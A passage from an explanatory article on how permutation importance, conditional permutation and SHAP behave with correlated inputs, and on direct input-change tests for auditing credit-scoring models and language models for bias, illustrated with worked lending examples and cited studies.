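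Extrapolation explains only part of this. Together, the two correlated columns carried more of the signal, so the forests also split on them more often, which made the forests' predictions respond more fully to them.

### Linear models are only partly safe

Linear models still ranked the inputs correctly in the same experiment. Hooker and Mentch prove that the rule for these models, 2 × weight² × variance, holds however strongly the inputs are correlated. A straight line continues in the same direction beyond the data, so the algorithm has no gaps to fill in.

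The theorem takes the weights as given, but correlation can distort the weights themselves. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases in which x2 was a nearly exact copy of x1 and neither was related to the outcome. They trained a linear model that also included products of pairs of inputs. It explained 99.7% of the variation in new data, but it contained the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2. As in their x1 − x2 example, the two halves cancel in the original data but not after x1 is shuffled. Through this term alone, the shuffle would raise the average squared error from about 0.01 to about 0.27.

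The damage can be much worse when a model multiplies inputs together. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, trained a similar model on house values in 506 districts of Boston. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large lots raised the squared error by about 220. Predicting the average house value for every district would give a squared error of only 84, which is the variance of the house values.

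Mase and colleagues plot that column against the crime rate in the same data. Shuffling produces districts with both large lots and high crime, which are very unlike the real ones.

SHAP values had the same fault, because SHAP also combines values from different records. For one district with a house value of 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), the model predicted 6.0, but the SHAP value of the property tax rate was 448. The model predicted around −1,000 for some of the combined records used to calculate that SHAP value.

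The random forest in the same study was much less affected. A forest's prediction is an average of outcomes in the training data, so it can't be anything like −1,000 when every house value in the data is positive. A forest's importance scores can still rank correlated inputs too high, as in the 2019 experiment.

### A test for unreliable bars

Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, offer a test that shows whether shuffling a column has pushed a forest into extrapolation. It works as follows:

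1. Add a column of random numbers to the data and train the forest. This column is independent of all the others, so shuffling it creates no impossible records.
2. Shuffle one of the real columns. For each shuffled record, find the training cases that end up in the same final group, or leaf, of each tree. These are the only cases behind the prediction.
3. Compute the average distance between the record and those cases.
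4. Do the same after shuffling the random column instead, and average the difference between the two distances over all records.
5. Randomly swap the two distances within each pair many times. The p-value is the share of these swaps that give a more extreme average difference than the real one.

A low p-value means that shuffling the real column moves records unusually far from the cases used to predict them. The 20-year-old with 30 years of employment would be far from the cases in her leaf in every tree. A tree that splits on age puts her with young people who have worked for a few years, and a tree that splits on employment puts her with people in their fifties.

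In simulations with eight columns and 500 cases, the p-values for two columns correlated at 0.75 were between 0.0001 and 0.0002. The median p-value for each of the independent columns was well above 0.5. The test also detected the dependence between two columns that were the sine and cosine of the same random angle. Each nearly determines the other, but their correlation is zero, so a table of correlations would not show the dependence.

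The bars can be badly out of order when the p-values are low. In one simulation, six of the eight columns formed two correlated groups of three. Shuffling ranked the two independent columns last, whereas conditional importance, which allows only plausible replacements, ranked them first. Foote and Krizanc treat the conditional ranking as the truth, which is debatable because the two methods measure different things.

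The test fails when there are many columns, because the distances between records become too similar to tell apart. Foote and Krizanc suggest first combining the columns into a few summary columns, but these are harder to interpret. The test also needs a forest trained with the extra random column, so an auditor can't run it on a lender's existing model, only on a close copy.

### Conditional permutation

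Conditional permutation avoids impossible records by shuffling only the part of a column that the other columns can't predict. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, analyse this procedure:

1. Train a second model to predict the column from the other inputs.
2. Subtract each person's predicted value from the actual value. The difference is the leftover.
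3. Shuffle the leftovers among the people.
4. Add each person's new leftover to their own predicted value.
5. Run the original model on the altered table and record the rise in error.

For the four borrowers, suppose that the second model predicts 2, 10, 18 and 34 years of employment from their ages.

| Age | Years employed | Predicted | Leftover | Shuffled leftover | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
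| 20 | 1 | 2 | −1 | +2 | 4 |
| 30 | 12 | 10 | +2 | −4 | 6 |
| 40 | 21 | 18 | +3 | −1 | 17 |
| 60 | 30 | 34 | −4 | +3 | 37 |

All four new records are plausible. The two younger borrowers still have less than 15 years of employment and the two older ones still have more, so the forest's predictions don't change. The importance of years of employment falls from 0.5 to 0, which is correct because the column has no effect of its own. But replacing age in the same way would also leave the predictions almost unchanged, even though arrears depend only on age.

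The second model takes extra work, but it doesn't need any outcomes, so a lender could train it on rejected applicants as well as accepted ones. It can also be simpler than the main model, because the inputs often have a simpler relationship with one another than with the outcome.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the method gives a useless column a score of zero if either of its two models is good. This happens when the main model ignores the column, however poor the replacements are, or when the replacements are accurate, even if the main model wrongly uses the column. Refit importance, by contrast, needs both the full and the retrained model to be accurate. The method's tolerance of one poor model helps an analyst looking for unnecessary inputs, but it is a drawback when checking for bias, because sex can score zero even when the model rates women lower for no good reason.

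*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) notes that ordinary t-tests are invalid for conditional importance because the variance they rely on vanishes when a column is useless. Reyero Lobo and colleagues propose a corrected test.

### Ways to draw plausible replacements

Shuffling leftovers works properly only if their spread doesn't depend on the other inputs. The spread of employment leftovers does depend on age, because a 20-year-old who is expected to have worked for two years can't have worked for four years less than that. If the shuffle had given her the −4 in the table, she would have had −2 years of employment.

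Borgonovo and colleagues fix this with a Gaussian transformation. They replace each value with the value at the same rank in a normal distribution, shuffle the leftovers on that scale, and convert each result back to the value at the matching rank in the original column. No result can then fall below the lowest value in the data, so no shuffled record can have negative years of employment.

The method was tested on the ten-input example with 2,000 cases. The first two inputs each had a true importance of 0.167 when they were independent and a true conditional importance of 0.033 when their correlation was 0.9. The restricted method came close to 0.033 for linear models and neural networks but was less consistent for forests. On the Boston data, the importance of large-lot zoning in the linear model fell from about 220 to 0.72.

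The new records are guaranteed to follow the same distribution as the real ones only if the columns are jointly normal after the transformation. The sine and cosine columns don't meet this condition. Given the cosine, the sine is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its predicted value is always zero and the leftover is the whole column. Shuffling the leftovers is then the same as ordinary shuffling.

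An analyst can also replace a person's value with one from a similar person. The original version of conditional permutation, from 2008, sorts cases into bins by the correlated columns and shuffles only within each bin. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, note that with many correlated columns the bins have to be wide, so the model can end up extrapolating again.

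*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) instead draws a column's values from the 20, 50 or 200 most similar cases, judging similarity by the two columns most correlated with it. The resulting rankings agreed with those from unrestricted sampling at 0.47 to 0.58 for Californian house prices and 0.80 to 0.82 for insurance data, where 1 means the same order.

**Gaussian models and forests.** If the columns are normally distributed, their means and correlations are enough to draw a replacement directly. For two columns with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the replacement for x1 comes from a normal distribution with

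mean = ρ × x2, variance = 1 − ρ²

This is fast, but it can't handle categories such as occupation, and errors in the estimated correlations often make it perform poorly, according to Reyero Lobo and colleagues. *xplainfi* also offers samplers based on trees and on adversarial random forests, which learn the distribution of the data. These can handle categories, and adversarial forests don't assume any particular distribution, but they take longer to run.

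A knockoff is an artificial version of a column. *Knockoffs Inference under Privacy Constraints* (2025) requires that knockoffs contain no information about the outcome beyond what is in the real inputs, and that swapping any set of columns with their knockoffs leave the joint distribution unchanged. These requirements are stricter than those for drawing one column at a time. *GRIP2* (2026) builds approximate knockoffs for columns that aren't normally distributed by converting them to normal scores, estimating their correlations, generating normal knockoffs and converting these back.

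*xplainfi* simulates an outcome equal to 2x1 + x3 plus noise. The input x2 has no effect on the outcome but correlates with x1 at 0.8. Ordinary shuffling gave x2 an importance of 0.152, while knockoffs gave it 0.004, which was not significantly above zero. Knockoffs also lowered the importance of x1 from 6.67 to 3.06, although its effect on the outcome was the same.

The choice of sampler can matter as much as the decision to use one. Borgonovo and colleagues also combined knockoffs with their Gaussian transformation. In theory, this should give the same importance as their first method if the transformed columns are jointly normal and the model predicts perfectly. On the Boston data, large-lot zoning scored 54 with knockoffs and 0.72 with shuffled leftovers, so at least one of these figures must be far from the true conditional importance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes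 that staying close to the real data generally requires an additional model, whose validity also needs checking.

### What a zero means in Version B

In Version B, any residence column can be predicted perfectly from its three copies. The leftovers are all zero, so shuffling them changes nothing.

| Input | Ordinary shuffling | Conditional permutation |
|---|---|---|
| Each residence column | 0.125 | 0 |
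| All four together | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Debt ratio | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Each zero shows that the column doesn't help to predict arrears once the model has all the others, which is also what refit importance showed. The zeros don't mean that the model ignores the columns or that neighbourhood has no effect on the scores. An auditor who read them that way would clear a model that scores people mainly by where they live.

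Near-copies have the same effect to a lesser degree. Hooker and Mentch prove a second theorem, for linear models whose inputs are also linearly related:

conditional importance = 2 × weight² × variance of the leftover

This is twice the refit importance, so a second neighbourhood column that correlates closely with R can push R below the debt ratio here too. This can happen even if the model gives the second column no weight and makes the same predictions as before.

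A conditional score above zero supports a firmer conclusion. Ewald and colleagues show that it implies an association between the column and the outcome even when the other inputs are known, whether or not the model is a good one. An ordinary permutation score doesn't imply this, as the term 0.36x1 − 0.36x2 demonstrated. (Both statements are about exact scores, so an estimate also has to be clearly larger than chance would produce.)

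Relative feature importance is a compromise that lets the analyst choose which columns the replacement values have to fit. For instance, a lender could draw values of R1 that are plausible given the applicant's debts but need not match the other three residence columns. In Version B this gives 0.125 again, because R and D are independent.

### The disagreement over which error is worse

Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional permutation or retraining. The title of their paper's 2021 version, written with Siyu Zhou, includes the phrase "variable importance requires at least one more model". Zhu and Apley think it is just as serious to underestimate an input that the model depends on. They argue that the correlation in the training data might not last. If a lender begins to attract people who changed careers late, age and years of employment will no longer be correlated, and it will matter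 which of the two the model uses.

The two sides also disagree about the correct answer. In the ten-input experiment, x1 has the same weight whether or not it is correlated with x2, so its importance should stay at 0.167 if judged by its weight. Borgonovo and colleagues take 0.033 as the ground truth. Both figures are correct, but 0.167 describes the formula that produces the predictions, while 0.033 also depends on how the inputs vary together in the population. A lender could change the second figure without changing the model, by attracting different applicants.

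Zhu and Apley propose a measure meant to avoid both faults. It divides a column into short intervals and records how the prediction changes when each person's value moves from one end of its interval to the other, with the person's other inputs fixed. The 20-year-old might move from 0 to 3 years of employment, but never to 30. The measure then adds up these small changes along paths through the data and takes the variance of the result.

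In a model that adds up its inputs, this gives weight² × variance at any correlation, which is 1.0 for R and 0.16 for D in Version A. It needs no second model and is much faster than shuffling. But it still fails on exact copies, because moving R1 even slightly in Version B makes the copies differ.

Mase and colleagues use only real records, comparing groups of people who resemble the applicant on different features, but their method can assign importance to a column that the model never uses. They also cite work in which an algorithm that was unfair to real people appeared fair because of its predictions for synthetic people. A lender could therefore be misled by extrapolation or use it deliberately to hide unfairness.

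### What to check first, and which method to use

An analyst should look at the shuffled records before trusting a permutation graph. The simplest check is to write a few rules that real records can't break, such as "years employed can't exceed age minus 14", and count how many shuffled records break them. The analyst can also plot the real and shuffled values of the most closely related columns on the same axes, as Mase and colleagues do, to find odd combinations that no simple rule covers.

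The next step is to compare the model's predictions before and after the shuffle. Borgonovo and colleagues plot the two distributions together, and in the Boston model the predictions for shuffled records had a long tail that those for real records lacked. This comparison works for any model and needs no retraining. It can miss problems in forests because their predictions always stay within the range of the training outcomes. For a forest with a modest number of columns, the TRIP test is a useful addition.

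If few shuffled records are odd and the predictions look normal, ordinary shuffling is good enough for judging how much the model's accuracy depends on each column. Otherwise the choice depends on the question:

- **How does this model respond to the input?** Shuffle closely related columns together, which keeps age and years of employment consistent with each other. For a bias check, record the change in predictions as well as the change in error.
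- **Does the input add information that the others lack?** Use conditional permutation, or retrain the model without the column.

When correlations are strong and an analyst needs a figure for each column as well as the group, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* recommends reporting both the unrestricted and the conditional results. For Version B, the lender would report 0.125 and 0 for each residence column, and 2.0 for all four together.

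## Checking whether the model uses an input

Interventional SHAP fills in missing features with values from any row of the background data, while conditional (or observational) SHAP uses only values that are plausible given the known features. This choice can determine whether a column that the model never reads gets a bar in the graph.

### Credit for a column that the model ignores

Suppose the lender buys the residence index from two suppliers. The two columns, R1 and R2, are identical, but the model gives R2 no weight and predicts R1 + 0.4D. The applicant from earlier has an index of 1.2 in both columns. Her debt ratio contributes −0.2 whatever else is known, so only the two residence columns need working out. Their payoffs are:

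| Features fixed | Conditional payoff | Interventional payoff |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| R2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| R1 and R2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The methods differ only when R2 alone is fixed. Conditional SHAP then fills in R1 with 1.2, the only value that fits, and the prediction rises. Interventional SHAP fills in R1 from other applicants, whose average is 0. The share of R2 is therefore

conditional: φ(R2) = ½ (1.2 − 0) + ½ (1.2 − 1.2) = 0.6

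interventional: φ(R2) = ½ (0 − 0) + ½ (1.2 − 1.2) = 0

R1 gets the rest of the 1.2, which is 0.6 under the conditional method and the full 1.2 under the interventional one. The same split applies to every applicant, so the conditional graph has two bars of 0.40, and the interventional graph has one of 0.80 and one of 0. In the conditional graph, a column with no weight ranks above the debt ratio, 0.40 to 0.32.

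An unused column can get a conditional bar even if it isn't identical to the column the model uses. If R1 and R2 are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the unused column's bar is 0.40 × ρ. A correlation of 0.5 gives a bar of 0.20.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional answer is correct. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. An experimenter would measure one input's effect by setting its value and letting the others vary as they normally do, and interventional SHAP does the same. They use a two-column example like the one above to prove that a column can have a nonzero conditional value even when the model doesn't depend on it.

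SHAP's original definition was conditional, but the software filled in values without restriction because that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the software's approximation correct and the definition mistaken, so they advise against changing the software to follow the definition more closely.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reach a similar view from a requirement they call Dummy, which says that a column that never affects the model's output should get zero importance. In one of their examples, the model squares y and ignores x. Almost everyone has x = 1 and a y of 1 or 2, so the average prediction is about 2.5. One rare person has x = 5 and y = 5, so her prediction is 25. Either value is enough to identify her, so conditional SHAP divides the difference of 22.5 equally between y and the unused x.

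They found the same problem in data on 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of the ten columns, but conditional SHAP gave nonzero values to the other seven. They warn that someone analysing fairness could wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to a column that it ignores, as required.

Conditional SHAP also has trouble when the numbers are so exact that no two people in the data share a value in any column. Any one value then identifies the person, so every column gets equal credit for the prediction. Treating close values as matches reduces the problem, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear rule for how close they should be.

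Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right method depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on LendingClub loans, then replaced up to ten of each applicant's features with their averages, starting with the feature that SHAP ranked highest. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted odds of default much faster. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional SHAP value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average.

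Conditional SHAP did better in their other test. The researchers used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They then trained a type of linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional SHAP spread the credit across each group, so its ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional SHAP's did. But interventional SHAP did about as well when used with a linear model that spreads its weights across correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

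The best argument for using conditional SHAP in bias checks is that it can assign importance to a column the model was never given. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths among 25,535 people without using body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave the index some importance, because the index correlates with waist size and other inputs. A lender could include sex when explaining a model that has no sex column, to see whether the model's inputs carry information about sex. The researchers concede that simpler methods, such as checking correlations, can also find inputs that act as proxies.

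Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. The interventional method relies on predictions for unrealistic records, while the conditional method needs an extra model of how the inputs are related. Conditional results also depend on which columns the analyst lists. For the model that predicts R × D, our applicant's prediction was −0.6 and each input got −0.3. If the analyst lists a second copy of R, the conditional shares become −0.4 for debt and −0.1 for each copy of R. The neighbourhood's total share shrinks from −0.3 to −0.2, even though the predictions don't change. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could disagree for this reason.

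*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between interventional and conditional methods as a controversy. For checking whether the model uses a column, though, the interventional method is better because it always gives zero importance to a column that can't change the output. With the conditional method, a column may get a bar only because it is correlated with another column that the model uses.

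### A misleading share of a single decision

SHAP can assign importance to an input that played no part in a decision, even when all the inputs are independent and the two methods agree. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with three yes-or-no inputs. It could describe a lender that approves existing customers whose account is in credit and new customers who have a guarantor.

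An existing customer with an overdrawn account and a guarantor applies, and the lender refuses her. The guarantor is irrelevant because the rule considers guarantors only for new customers. If all combinations of answers are equally common, the average approval rate is 0.5 and her SHAP values are:

| Input | SHAP value |
|---|---|
| Existing customer | −0.25 |
| Account overdrawn | −0.375 |
| Has a guarantor | +0.125 |

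Huang and Marques-Silva call an input irrelevant if it belongs to no minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction. They found cases where an irrelevant input gets a nonzero SHAP value, and others where a relevant input gets a SHAP value of zero.

Their definition applies to one prediction at a time. The rule uses guarantors when it assesses new customers, so a global graph with a bar for guarantors would be correct, but it would be wrong to tell this applicant that her guarantor helped.

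### Use that gets no credit

Permutation importance can miss an input that affects every score. Suppose half of the applicants are women, and sex is unrelated to arrears and the other inputs. The lender's model still adds 0.15 to each woman's predicted arrears and subtracts 0.15 from each man's. The table leaves out the noise to make the effect easier to see.

| Applicant | True arrears | Prediction | Squared error | Sex after shuffling | New prediction | New squared error |
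|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1.0 | 1.15 | 0.0225 | Man | 0.85 | 0.0225 |
| Woman | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.0225 | Woman | 0.35 | 0.0225 |
| Man | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.0225 | Woman | 0.75 | 0.0225 |
| Man | −0.4 | −0.55 | 0.0225 | Man | −0.55 | 0.0225 |

Each prediction is off by 0.15 both before and after the shuffle, so sex has a permutation importance of zero. With noise, the importance would vary slightly between shuffles but still average zero. The mean absolute SHAP value of sex is 0.15.

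Because of the penalty, the lender would refuse 21.5% of women and 14.3% of men if it refused anyone with predicted arrears above 1.0, although both groups have the same debts, neighbourhoods and arrears.

A model can learn an unfounded penalty like this when its training outcomes differ from the outcomes in the test. For instance, the lender might train it on loan officers' old risk ratings and test it on actual repayments. If the officers rated women's risk 0.3 too high, the model would learn to do the same. Sex would have an importance of zero when measured against repayments, but 0.045 when measured against the old ratings, because the penalty helps the model reproduce the officers' bias.

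If women's true arrears were 0.1 lower than men's, the importance measured against repayments would be −0.015, meaning that shuffling the column would improve the predictions. So the less justified a penalty is, the lower the input's permutation importance. Someone checking for bias who skips inputs with no bar on the graph may miss those whose use is least justified.

### Changing one input and rerunning the model

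The most direct way to find out whether a model uses an input is to change that input and nothing else:

1. Run the finished model on a set of real applicants and record each score and decision.
2. Change the input for every applicant and leave the other columns alone. For a yes-or-no column, swap the answer. For a number, try several realistic changes, such as five and ten years of age, because the model may respond only when a value crosses a threshold.
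3. Run the same model again.
4. Subtract one score from the other for each applicant, always in the same direction (for example, the score as a woman minus the score as a man).
5. Report the average change, its standard deviation and the number of decisions flipped in each direction.

The test doesn't need outcomes, so it can include applicants whom the lender refused. The model with the sex penalty predicts arrears 0.30 higher when an applicant is entered as a woman than as a man, and this difference is the same for every applicant. Switching the sex changes about 72 decisions in every 1,000, all to the disadvantage of women. Changing the unused column R2 doesn't change any score.

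The average alone can hide an input's effect. If a model adds 0.3 for women under 40 and subtracts 0.3 for an equal number of older women, the average change is zero but the standard deviation is 0.3. Averages within age groups would then show which women's predictions rise and which fall.

Flips can cancel in the same way, which is why the direction matters. McNemar's test checks whether one direction is more common than chance would explain:

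statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. A result above 3.84 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. With 40 refusals that happen only as a woman and 20 that happen only as a man, the statistic is 6.7.

The direct test can understate or miss the model's use of an input when other columns carry similar information. In Version B, raising R1 by one moves the score by only 0.25, while raising all four residence columns together moves it by 1.0. If a model used the higher of two identical indexes, lowering just one of them would not change the score at all. The analyst should therefore also change closely related columns as a group, which avoids some impossible records too.

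The test can't reveal whether the model uses a protected attribute through its proxies, because changing the recorded sex doesn't change the proxies. It also measures only the effect of changing that entry. A woman might have had a different job and income if she had been a man, but the test holds both fixed.

### Language models that score named fields

Language models can also assess applicants from a list of named fields, and the direct test works on them without access to their internals. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on mortgage applications that real lenders had denied. Each prompt listed eight fields, including income, loan amount and debt-to-income ratio. Two others gave the neighbourhood's income relative to the surrounding area and its percentage of minority residents.

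The researchers presented each application twice, first with the figures for its real neighbourhood, which had a large minority population, and then with those for a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. They matched the two neighbourhoods' relative incomes to within 10%, so the main change was the minority percentage. This gave 8,373 pairs.

The largest gap was in applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of them with the real neighbourhood and 34.0% with the white neighbourhood. The table shows the average gap in percentage points across 15 combinations of state and group, and the effect of adding an instruction about fairness to the prompt.

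| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

Telling a model to ignore a field evidently doesn't guarantee that it will. Each gap is a net figure, so the number of decisions that flipped is at least as large as the gap.

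Mistral-7B looks almost neutral in the table, but its stated reasons for denial changed with the neighbourhood, which a test that recorded only decisions would have missed. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, when it denied both versions of an application, it gave "Other" as a reason 51.3% of the time with the real neighbourhood and 7.7% of the time with the white one.

The results may overstate what a lender would see. The prompts had no credit scores, which could have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood, and the researchers didn't use the chat format each model was trained on. They also didn't test the larger commercial models that lenders are more likely to use.

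In a second mortgage study, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Google's Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved the two versions at similar rates and with similar confidence, so any flipped decisions must have roughly cancelled out. The two studies don't contradict each other, because these applications did include credit scores and a name is a weaker signal than a stated minority percentage.

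*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested how five models scored candidates in a Japanese setting when only the gender of the name changed. Across 2,976 pairs, the version with a woman's name scored 0.162 points higher on average. This average was 0.219 standard deviations, so the standard deviation was about 0.74 points, more than four times the average change. Many candidates' scores must therefore have changed by much more than 0.162 points, or in the other direction.

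*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found no evidence that names affected hiring scores on average across jobs and models, but it found examples suggesting that they might for particular combinations of model and job. An employer should therefore test the model it uses on the job it is filling.

Changing several inputs at once can hide which ones the model uses. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Batista and Chintalapudi (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying names, pronouns, affiliations and gender-coded descriptions together. They then separated these cues on 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for only about a third to three fifths of the gender gap. The descriptions had an effect in every combination of model and recruiter role they tested. Attributing the whole gap to the name would therefore have overstated its effect.

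A language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so the analyst should also rerun some unchanged applications and count how often the decision flips. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026), which covers 11 models, reports that demographic changes flipped at most 4.7% of decisions in any domain, below its noise baseline of 5%. The direction of the flips also matters. Random flips should go both ways, so a 4% flip rate would still be worrying if nearly every flip hurt the same group.

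### Looking inside the model

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, argue that changing words in the input is too narrow a test for a concept like gender, which a model can infer from many other words. They look for a direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to gender. They then make the explicit gender markers in an application neutral, shift those numbers along that direction and record how the output changes. In four simulated tasks, including credit scoring and college admissions, this method often showed substantial dependence on protected attributes where changing the words showed little.

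Tripathy and Buckmann did something similar with race. They averaged the internal differences between the two versions of their applications and added the average back at sensitive layers, which reversed nearly all of the decisions they targeted. The effect was much stronger in one direction than in the other.

These results show that the model holds information about race or gender that could influence its decisions, but not that it influenced ordinary decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied the average difference by 5 to 40, so the change they applied was far larger than any a name produced. In the ordinary test, the names made no clear difference to Gemma-3's approval rate. The hidden information is still a risk, because the researchers could also produce biased decisions by rewording the prompt or retraining a small part of the model.

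### Use by the model and causes in the world

When the direct test shows that a model uses an input, that input is a cause of the model's output. Janzing and colleagues stress that this is separate from causation in the real world, where the outcome may even cause the input.

SHAP's documentation includes an example by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*. They simulated 10,000 subscribers to a product and trained a boosted tree model on eight features to predict who would renew. The three longest bars in the SHAP graph were the discount offered, advertising spending and the number of bugs that the customer had reported. Because the data were simulated, the researchers could compare the model's use of each feature with its true effect:

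| Feature | Effect on the model's prediction | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| More bugs reported | Renewal more likely | None |
| Larger discount | Renewal less likely | Slightly more likely |
| More advertising | Renewal more likely | None |

Customers who need the product use it more, report more bugs and tend to renew. Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem likely to leave. The model had no column for how much a customer needed the product, so it used bug reports and discounts as indirect measures of that need. This improved its predictions, but adding bugs to the product would still lose customers.

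Advertising had a different problem. The company spent more on advertising to customers who used the product heavily or had recently upgraded, both of which affect renewal. The model had columns for both, but advertising spending summarised them in one number.

Dillon and colleagues corrected the advertising result with double machine learning. This method predicts advertising and renewal separately from the other columns, then checks whether the prediction errors are related. The p-value was 0.85, so there was no evidence that advertising affected renewal. For discounts, the method wrongly estimated a large negative effect because no column recorded how much the customer needed the product. Without that information, the company would need an experiment, such as giving discounts at random.

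If changing the residence index R raises an applicant's predicted arrears, the model uses R, even if neighbourhoods don't cause arrears. The lender therefore can't defend itself by saying that they don't.

### Signals that nobody thought to test

The direct test requires someone to choose the input. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) investigated whether explanations can reveal a misleading signal that nobody suspects in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Some of their image models estimated a child's stage of development from hand X-rays. In one version of the training data, they stamped a hospital tag on every X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a model could learn the tag instead of the bones.

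To confirm that a model had learned the tag, the researchers used a form of the direct test. They added the tag to X-rays that the model had placed in other classes and counted how many the model now classified as pre-puberty. They considered a model to be relying on the tag if more than 85% of these X-rays switched, and normal if fewer than 10% did.

They then compared heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that supposedly mattered, using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images. When the tag was present and the model relied on it, the four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against a perfect heatmap of the tag. When the tag was present but a normal model didn't use it, the methods still scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an analyst could easily have concluded that the normal model was using the tag.

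The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend dog-breed models for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for the models that relied on a misleading signal were:

| Explanation shown | Not told about possible signals | Told about them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

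Explanations made people a little more cautious, but the only people who clearly rejected the faulty models were those who knew about possible signals and saw the named concepts. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background, which is hard to see.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations do contain the missing information, even if people can't see it. For each of several misleading signals, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that didn't. A separate classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then had to tell which of the other 60 relied on the signal. It was right between 57% and 100% of the time, depending on the images, the signal and the type of explanation, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded even on images that didn't contain the signal.

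The reply contradicts the first study less than its title suggests. The classifier had learned from 70 models that relied on the same signal, and an auditor who could train those models would already suspect that signal. The images were also simple computer-generated shapes. Together, the two studies suggest that an explanation can confirm a problem an auditor already suspects, but is unlikely to reveal an unsuspected one on its own.

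A table with named columns is easier to check than an X-ray because every input has a label. With 20 yes-or-no columns and 5,000 applicants, changing each column in turn takes 100,000 extra predictions, so there is little reason to test only the suspicious columns. But a signal can be confined to particular values within a column. In their study, Kaur and colleagues deliberately used the age 38 in place of missing values. To find this fault, an analyst would have to change ages in small steps and look for a jump in the predictions.

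Free text, unlike a table, has no list of columns to test. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), on biases that language models don't mention in their answers, uses a language model to write two versions of a loan application, with a given concept clearly present in one and clearly absent from the other, changing as little else as possible. This method can test many more concepts than an auditor could by writing the versions by hand, but it can only detect the effect of concepts that have already been listed for testing.

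## Tracing unequal outcomes to protected attributes and proxies

The direct test shows whether a model uses an input, but not whether one group ends up worse off because of it. An importance graph doesn't show this either, since none of the usual measures compares groups.

A missing bar is therefore no evidence of fairness. In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) trained a model on US census data to predict who earned over $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The penalty reduced the importance of sex to zero, but the two models made the same prediction for more than 98% of people, and the gap between men and women in predicted high earnings fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The retrained model relied more on marital status and on a "relationship" column, whose values include "husband" and "wife".

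A tiny bar can mislead in the same way when a group is small. The public-assistance column had a bar of only 0.039, but it raised recipients' average score by 1.0 relative to everyone else's. A long bar may have nothing to do with a disparity, because an input can change everyone's scores a lot without changing one group's more than another's.

To trace a disparity to its sources, an analyst can:

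1. Measure the disparity between the groups.
2. Divide it among the inputs.
3. Test the main contributors as proxies.
4. Judge whether their use is justified.

### Measuring the disparity

The analyst needs to know which group each person belongs to, even if the model never receives that information. Lenders rarely record race, so they often estimate it from surnames and addresses, as Sharma explains.

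The analyst also has to choose what to compare across groups. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) describes three common standards. One requires equal selection rates. Another requires equal error rates among people with the same true outcome, so that creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in every group. A third requires predictions to be equally reliable in every group. A model generally can't meet all three at once when the groups' true outcomes differ, so the choice is partly ethical.

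In Version A of the lending example, suppose half of the applicants belong to an ethnic minority. On average, their residence index is 0.8 higher than the majority's, their debt ratio is 0.1 lower, and their predicted arrears are 0.76 higher. If the lender refuses anyone with predicted arrears above 1.0, and these predictions are roughly normally distributed within each group, it refuses about 27% of the minority and 9% of the majority.

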